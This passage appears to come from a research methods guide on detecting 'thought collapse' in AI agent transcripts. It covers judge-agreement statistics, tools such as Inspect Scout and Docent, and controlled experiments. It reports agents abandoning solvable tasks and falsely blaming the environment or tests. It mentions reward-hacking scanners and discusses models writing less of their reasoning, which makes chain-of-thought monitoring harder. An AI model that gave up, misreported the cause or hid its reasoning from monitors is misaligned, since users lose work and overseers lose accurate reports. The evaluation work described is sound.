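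People should check a sample of the judge's answers. The share of answers on which they agree can be misleading if the behavior is rare. Suppose a person and a judge each find abandonment in 10 percent of rounds and agree on 90 percent of all rounds. They would agree on 82 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this case, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, only moderate agreement. Bogdanov and colleagues reported a κ of 0.83 between people and their judge on a sample of 200 explanations.

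A high score shows only that the judge follows its definitions. Dubois and colleagues' judge for refusals reached an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 samples. F1 combines the share of real cases that a judge finds with the share of its reports that are correct, with 1 as a perfect score. While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some models abandoned tasks and claimed that the task was unsolvable or the environment was broken, so they expanded their definition of indirect refusal to include this behavior. Research on thought collapse needs separate labels for abandonment and blame, because either can occur without the other.

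Judges are much worse at deciding whether the environment was at fault. Mohl and colleagues tested two models as judges on transcripts from several benchmarks. For tool failures, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.27 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.14. GPT-5.4 found 74 percent of the real cases, but its F1 score implies that only about one in six of its reports was correct. The judges often lacked information about the task. In one benchmark, agents were supposed to install missing software themselves, but the judges treated its absence as a fault. A judge can therefore record that a model blamed the tests, but researchers should use a reference solution or human review to check whether the model was right.

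Even the human reviewers may have been too generous, because they could see the judges' answers before giving their own. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding these answers.

The size of the sample depends on how many cases the reader misses. If 5 percent of trials contain thought collapse and a person notices 80 percent of those cases, the chance of finding none in n trials is

(1 − 0.05 × 0.8)^n

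This falls below 5 percent at about 75 trials, or about 120 if the judge notices only half of the cases. Measuring how many cases a judge misses is harder. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed cases, so if one trial in ten contains the behavior, people have to read about 1,000 trials.

### Tools for transcript analysis

Inspect Scout is an open-source tool that UK AISI built with Meridian Labs. It runs scanners, which are programs or language-model judges that look for a pattern in each transcript. The tool can process thousands of transcripts in parallel, according to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. It can also import records from other software, including Claude Code, and compare a scanner's answers with human labels, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*.

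Scout has ready-made scanners for refusals and unavailable commands, but thought collapse would need a custom one. An example scanner from UK AISI checks whether a misconfigured environment prevented the agent from completing its task. To detect external attribution, a scanner should check separately whether the model blamed the environment and whether the environment was at fault. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, also uses Scout on a large scale. Its *Running Scout Scans* lists scanners for broken environments and for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

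Docent, from the research organization Transluce, suits a more open-ended search. It applies a question to each transcript separately and then groups the answers, as Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains. An analyst could ask how the model explained its last failure and group the explanations by what the model blamed.

*Transect* (2026) describes a tool for long runs that extracts recorded facts without a language model and uses a judge only to classify behavior. The facts include messages people sent during the run and, for some records, the prompt the software used to summarize the conversation. They help an analyst avoid crediting the model with a recovery that followed a person's advice, or comparing rounds before and after a summary as if they had the same context.

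None of these tools is necessary for length or exact repeats, which a short script can calculate.

### When the reasoning is hidden

Providers may show only a summary of the reasoning, which is a poor guide to effort and may leave out approaches the model rejected. Usage records can still show how many reasoning tokens the model used, which is how Codex users noticed reasoning that stopped at 516 tokens.

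Even the full trace may not match the computation that produced the answer. A model could consider an approach without writing about it, or write "I'm done trying" because that phrase fits a long series of failures. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore treat stated reasons as behavior and don't assume that those reasons caused the agents' choices.

For now, it seems less of a concern that models will deliberately disguise their reasoning. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, researchers told 13 reasoning models to change how they wrote their reasoning, such as by using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The frontier models complied in 0.1 to 15.4 percent of cases and became less able to comply as their reasoning got longer. But OpenAI notes that poor control does not guarantee that people can monitor the reasoning, and a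 trace can be incomplete even if the model isn't trying to hide anything.

A model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down. In a *Fortune* article on safety experts' concerns about OpenAI's Astra model, Kahn (2026) describes a technique that passes information through the same part of a model several times before the model writes anything, and reports that OpenAI used it in part of Astra. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that Astra appears to write down less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable. But he also expects monitoring to get harder over time, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

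A shorter trace in a newer model is therefore not evidence of thought collapse. Comparing rounds within one trial is safer, but only if the model does about the same amount of unwritten computation per token in each round.

Kahn also describes a method called Prefix Sliding, which keeps the original prompt and the most recent reasoning but discards much of the reasoning in between. A failed attempt can therefore remain in the transcript after it has left the model's context, so an analyst testing the effect of past failures has to know which text was still in context.

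If no reasoning is available, the analyst can still examine submissions, verdicts and tool calls. If the model keeps submitting the same program, the analyst can tell that it has stopped making progress, but not whether it considered other approaches first.

### Controls that separate the causes

These measures can show that a model's effort fell, but not why. To find the cause, an experimenter can pause a trial after, say, eight failed rounds and continue copies of it under different conditions. One copy continues with the usual verdicts, and each of the others changes one thing. The experimenter repeats every condition many times and compares the next few rounds.

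| Control | If effort returns | If effort stays low |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start with only the task statement | Something in the old conversation reduced effort | The cause may be saved files or the service that runs the model |
| Neutral text in place of most failed rounds, with the same total length | The failures had an effect beyond the length of the context | A long context may be enough to reduce effort |
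| A correct explanation of the latest failure | The lack of a diagnosis contributed | The model may lack a needed idea or fail to use the explanation |

For a model without saved notes, a fresh start is the same as round 1 of a new trial, so longer output is expected. The success rate is more informative. If fresh starts solve the task more often than continued trials with the same number of tokens, staying in the old conversation hurts performance.

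The neutral-text condition should keep the first attempt and its verdict. Otherwise, the model has to start from scratch, which could make its output longer for an unrelated reason. Another version keeps all the failed attempts but replaces each verdict with a message that acknowledges the submission without judging it. This separates the effect of seeing old attempts from the effect of being told that they failed. When *Feedback That Backfires* made this change for small agents, 83 percent of the increased tendency to repeat a command remained.

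The diagnostic condition needs its own comparison, such as an equally long explanation of an unrelated failure.

The last control is a task known to be impossible, such as one with a time limit too short even to read the input. The model should be allowed to decline both this task and a similar one that it can solve. If it blames the task in 40 percent of impossible trials and 36 percent of solvable ones, its complaints are almost no help in telling the two apart. If the figures are 80 and 5 percent, a complaint is good evidence that something is wrong with the task. Likewise, if the model gives up equally early on both tasks, its stopping does not depend on whether the task can be solved.
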